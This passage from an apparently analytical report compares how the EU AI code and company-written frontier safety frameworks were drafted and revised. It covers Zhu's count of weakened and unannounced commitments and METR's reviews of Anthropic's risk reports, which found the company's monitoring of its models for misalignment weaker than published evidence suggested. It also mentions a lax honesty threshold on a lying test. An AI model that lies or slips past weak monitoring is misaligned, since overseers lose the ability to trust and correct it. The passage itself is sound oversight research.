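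Coglianese has the stronger case, because supporters promised large benefits and the record doesn't show them. His results also count against the idea that a small, balanced committee would write a safety code quickly. If its members have opposing interests and each can block the text, they can take as long as a larger group, as the war-of-attrition model predicts.

### What carries over to a code that appointed experts write

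A form letter contains one argument however many people send it. This should hold wherever drafters rather than voters decide, whether or not a court will review the result. The furniture example should also apply there. When providers and campaigners settle a disputed measure between themselves, the burden may fall on people who took no part in the negotiation.

The evidence on responsiveness applies less well to the EU code. According to Balla, the EPA pays attention to the substance of comments because it expects to be sued. The EU code's chairs had no duty to answer the written submissions they received. If a US agency had removed a commitment to protect whistleblowers despite serious objections, it would have had to explain why.

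Meeting that duty takes time. The EPA's ordinary rules in Coglianese's comparison took about three years, and the EU code took about one. In a study of 854 rules that Tran and colleagues discuss, the legal scholar Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies often cite comments to build a record they can defend in court. Drafters with a fixed deadline could instead publish short reasons for rejecting the main objections. This would take less time and let outsiders check the reasoning, but nobody could enforce the practice.

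Yackee and Yackee's results may understate how much companies can influence a voluntary code. A chemical company that loses an argument with the EPA still has to obey the rule, but an AI provider can refuse to sign the code, which gives it more leverage over the drafters.

Forged identities should be less of a problem in the EU process, because the AI Office approved the participants and nobody could have registered millions of fake ones. But approval does not limit how much each participant submits. With AI, an organisation can turn one objection into 200 pages of plausible technical argument with almost no effort. The EU chairs had only a few weeks between the first and second drafts, so they would have had to skim such a submission or let software summarise it.

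## Safety frameworks written by AI companies alone

Several AI companies wrote safety rules for themselves before any law required it, and no outsider had a vote or a right to comment. These documents include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. The company promises to test for those capabilities and to take certain steps if a model crosses a threshold.

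Company staff write these frameworks, and the company can change them at any time. Staff may also decide how strictly to apply them. For example, the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy let the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures if the required safeguards weren't ready.

### A threshold for AI that does AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research and development because models that can do this work could speed up the creation of their successors, leaving less time for testing. The danger is no longer remote, since the company estimates that its model Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the safety advocate Nathan Calvin cites this figure.

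Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main policy, and revised the framework's research threshold in March, June and July 2026. In June it said the new wording would "better reflect the underlying threat model", and in July it aligned the threshold with a new version of the main policy. Company staff then assessed the company's own models and published the results in August in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also described the updated threshold.

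METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked that assessment using unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this view in November, nearly four months after that date.

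Anthropic may have had good reasons for each revision, since a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the company wrote the threshold, moved it and made the first judgement about whether its models had crossed it, without needing anyone else's agreement at any stage.

Anthropic also loosened its commitments on dangerous models. Until February 2026, it promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's security. It now promises to delay development, as needed, only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors.

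DeepMind's threshold for the same danger became harder to check. It once covered a model that could speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. In September 2025 DeepMind announced thresholds that it described as "sharpened". For this one, it dropped the number, replaced the years with "historical rates" and limited the threshold to models that somebody has already used to achieve such a speedup. Two inspectors who agreed on every fact about a model could now disagree about whether it meets the threshold.

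### First versions and revisions

The framework dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks and what they tell readers about the changes.

| Text | First version | Latest version | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2026 | 8 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 | 3 |
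| Naver | June 2024 | July 2026 | 1 |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | 1 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 | 1 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 | 4 |
| EU code | July 2025 | July 2025 | 0 |

Companies writing alone finished first, as the theory predicted. Anthropic published its policy almost 22 months before the EU code, and OpenAI published its own about 19 months before. The EU's drafters could also build on these early texts.

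The other companies published later. Seven of the twelve developers that Zhu studied published their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. An outside deadline probably hurried them, as the AI Act's deadline hurried the EU code.

Companies can also revise their frameworks quickly. Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026. This speed helps when a new danger appears, but it lets companies remove commitments just as quickly.

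### Outside evaluation in the frameworks and the EU code

The EU code requires providers to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, with two exceptions. In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The 2025 version of its framework leaves outside evaluation to its discretion. In August 2025 xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

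Both companies signed the EU code's safety chapter, so they have committed to using outside evaluators anyway. On this requirement, the code that a thousand people commented on is stricter than the frameworks the companies wrote alone, and neither company can weaken it unilaterally.

But the frameworks were sometimes more specific than the code. Anthropic used to promise a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Until June 2026, xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone could check that criterion, although a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. xAI then replaced the threshold with general "risk acceptance criteria" and a margin of security, in wording similar to the EU code's.

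A public code can lower a company's standards. Microsoft discussed improvements to its framework every six months until 2026, when it changed the interval to twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU code provides for a yearly review.

### What companies disclosed about their revisions

A company that writes its own rules has nobody to lobby, so the usual evidence of capture is missing. Outsiders can still check whether the company weakened its commitments over time and whether it told readers when it did. Zhu set out to measure both.

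Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks except three that were no longer available. The collection contains 43 framework files and nine related documents. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 12 of their 19 revisions commitment by commitment. Zhu counted any statement about what the company would do, from "must" down to "may", as a commitment, and found 710 in the 12 revisions, including new ones.

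Zhu recorded whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would publish or what would follow from a test result.

Zhu then read the company's explanation of the revision and asked whether someone who read nothing else would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

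| Change | Company's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced a ban on releasing "high" risk models with release after safeguards | The change log stated it | Announced |
| Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly reviews | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI made outside access discretionary | No mention | Silent |

Companies had published explanations for eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies fully announced 140 (36%), partly announced 134 (34%) and did not mention 118 (30%). Zhu's main figure, 64%, combines the partly announced and unmentioned changes. xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them.

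Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially across all 12 revisions, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Zhu counted commitments that changed in both directions as weaker, but excluding them lowers the share only to 70%. Including the 173 new commitments lowers it further, to just under half of all material changes. A third of the new commitments came from a single revision by Meta.

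Companies did not fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, which made weakenings harder to spot. The shares they didn't mention at all were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. They usually named the subject of a weakened commitment but often didn't say that it had been weakened. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight explained revisions, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time, though some of those revisions had only two or four strengthenings to compare.

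A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, shows readers every change to a policy. Long explanations have not done so. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it published more than 14,000 words about the revision and was open about loosening promises that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but it fully announced only 28 of 86 material changes. Anthropic published a redline for five of its eight revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

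Some changes came without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file with one that no longer covered models that matched the most advanced ones without surpassing them, but both files were labeled 1.1.

Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. People who write change logs may describe the new features they are proud of. The results fit the prediction that companies will avoid the commitments they find most burdensome, since several loosened promises to pause or to withhold a model. But Zhu had no other kind of regulation to compare them with. Nobody has made the same count for the EU code's drafts, where whistleblower protections also shrank without a published explanation.

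### How far to trust the figures

AI models did much of the coding. A version of Claude first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking 45 and changing one.

The same model repeated the work three times. Its runs largely agreed with one another, but less with Zhu about what companies had announced. Zhu reviewed the 249 disputed cases and had fresh copies of the model code them without seeing the earlier answers. By the end, the share of changes that companies hadn't mentioned had fallen from 53% to 30%, while the combined figure had fallen only from 67% to 64%. The combined figure is therefore much more reliable than the share of unmentioned changes.

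Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's verdicts on disclosure was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a company had announced a change fully or partly. The models' overall rates (52% and 55%) were close to Zhu's 58% for the same sample.

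No second person coded anything, and every model came from the Claude family, so the models may share mistakes. Anthropic makes Claude, so the models might also have coded its policy too leniently. They probably didn't, because the final codes count 88% of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments as weakenings, compared with 67% for the other companies. A human coder or another company's model would still have been a better check.

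### The case for letting companies write the rules

Companies know their models before anyone else does, and fixed rules can go out of date within months. Magic, a start-up building AI for programming, based one threshold on scoring 50% in a coding test and had to update the comparison scores less than three weeks after publication. Mowshowitz writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible.

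Calvin criticizes Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. He also objects that the compliance framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

Public bodies can revise rules too, so the need for flexibility doesn't settle who should have the power to change them. The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law, and NIST dropped Rainbow within months of a successful attack. Public bodies may be slower than a company, but they have less reason to relax a rule because it has become expensive.

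A company acting alone also risks falling behind if it pauses while its rivals continue. Anthropic gave this as one reason for its February revision, saying it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. A code that binds several competitors reduces this pressure, which is an argument for common rules regardless of how many people help write them.

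The AI researcher Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. If she is right, a public code can't supply those methods either, but it can require companies to publish evidence that others might use to develop them.

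### Publication becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must send each update to the AI Office with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

Zhu objects that a company can justify a revision without listing everything it changed. In the three explained revisions before 2026, companies did not fully announce 60% of material changes. In the five since then, the figure was 67%. These are too few revisions to judge SB 53, but there is no sign yet that it has helped. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. The AI Office receives the old and new texts, so it could already make such a list.

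### A small expert group that published its feedback

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, involved more people than a company acting alone but far fewer than a process with a thousand participants. Twenty-three people wrote it, all from Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of the 24 named reviewers was listed as working for an AI company. They included Yoshua Bengio, who was also helping to write the EU code, and Arvind Narayanan, who had taken part in the Do Not Track talks.

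The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, invited comments through a form and received more than 60 submissions. It released the final report 91 days later. The most visible change was a new section that sorts the feedback into requests for clarification, criticisms of substance and ideas for further work, then describes the revisions. The EU code's chairs published no comparable account.

The Californian group had an easier task because it recommended principles, such as protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and took no position on any particular bill. No company had to sign the result, so none could win concessions by threatening to refuse. The report still shows that a small group can consult outsiders and explain its response without a long delay.

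### What reviewers with access could find

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. The reviewers read the internal version of the risk report, which included examples that no number of public commenters could have found in the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

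The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This verdict is more useful than simple agreement because limited capability will stop protecting against harm as models improve.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so they could not discover problems its staff had missed or left out. Anthropic could also veto the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

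METR had much wider access for its November work, but readers could see less of what it found. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. METR could state its conclusions freely and list what it had to leave out. Readers still have to trust its judgement because they can't check the redacted evidence themselves, whereas anyone could check the attack on SIKE by running it.

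Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR doesn't deserve that much trust. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. However, METR's willingness to say that Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold is evidence that it doesn't merely approve what it is shown.

Gyges' other objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR can sometimes influence a text. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of an earlier risk report, and the second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. But if Anthropic rejects a criticism, METR can only publish it, while the AI Office can demand information and the Commission can impose a fine.
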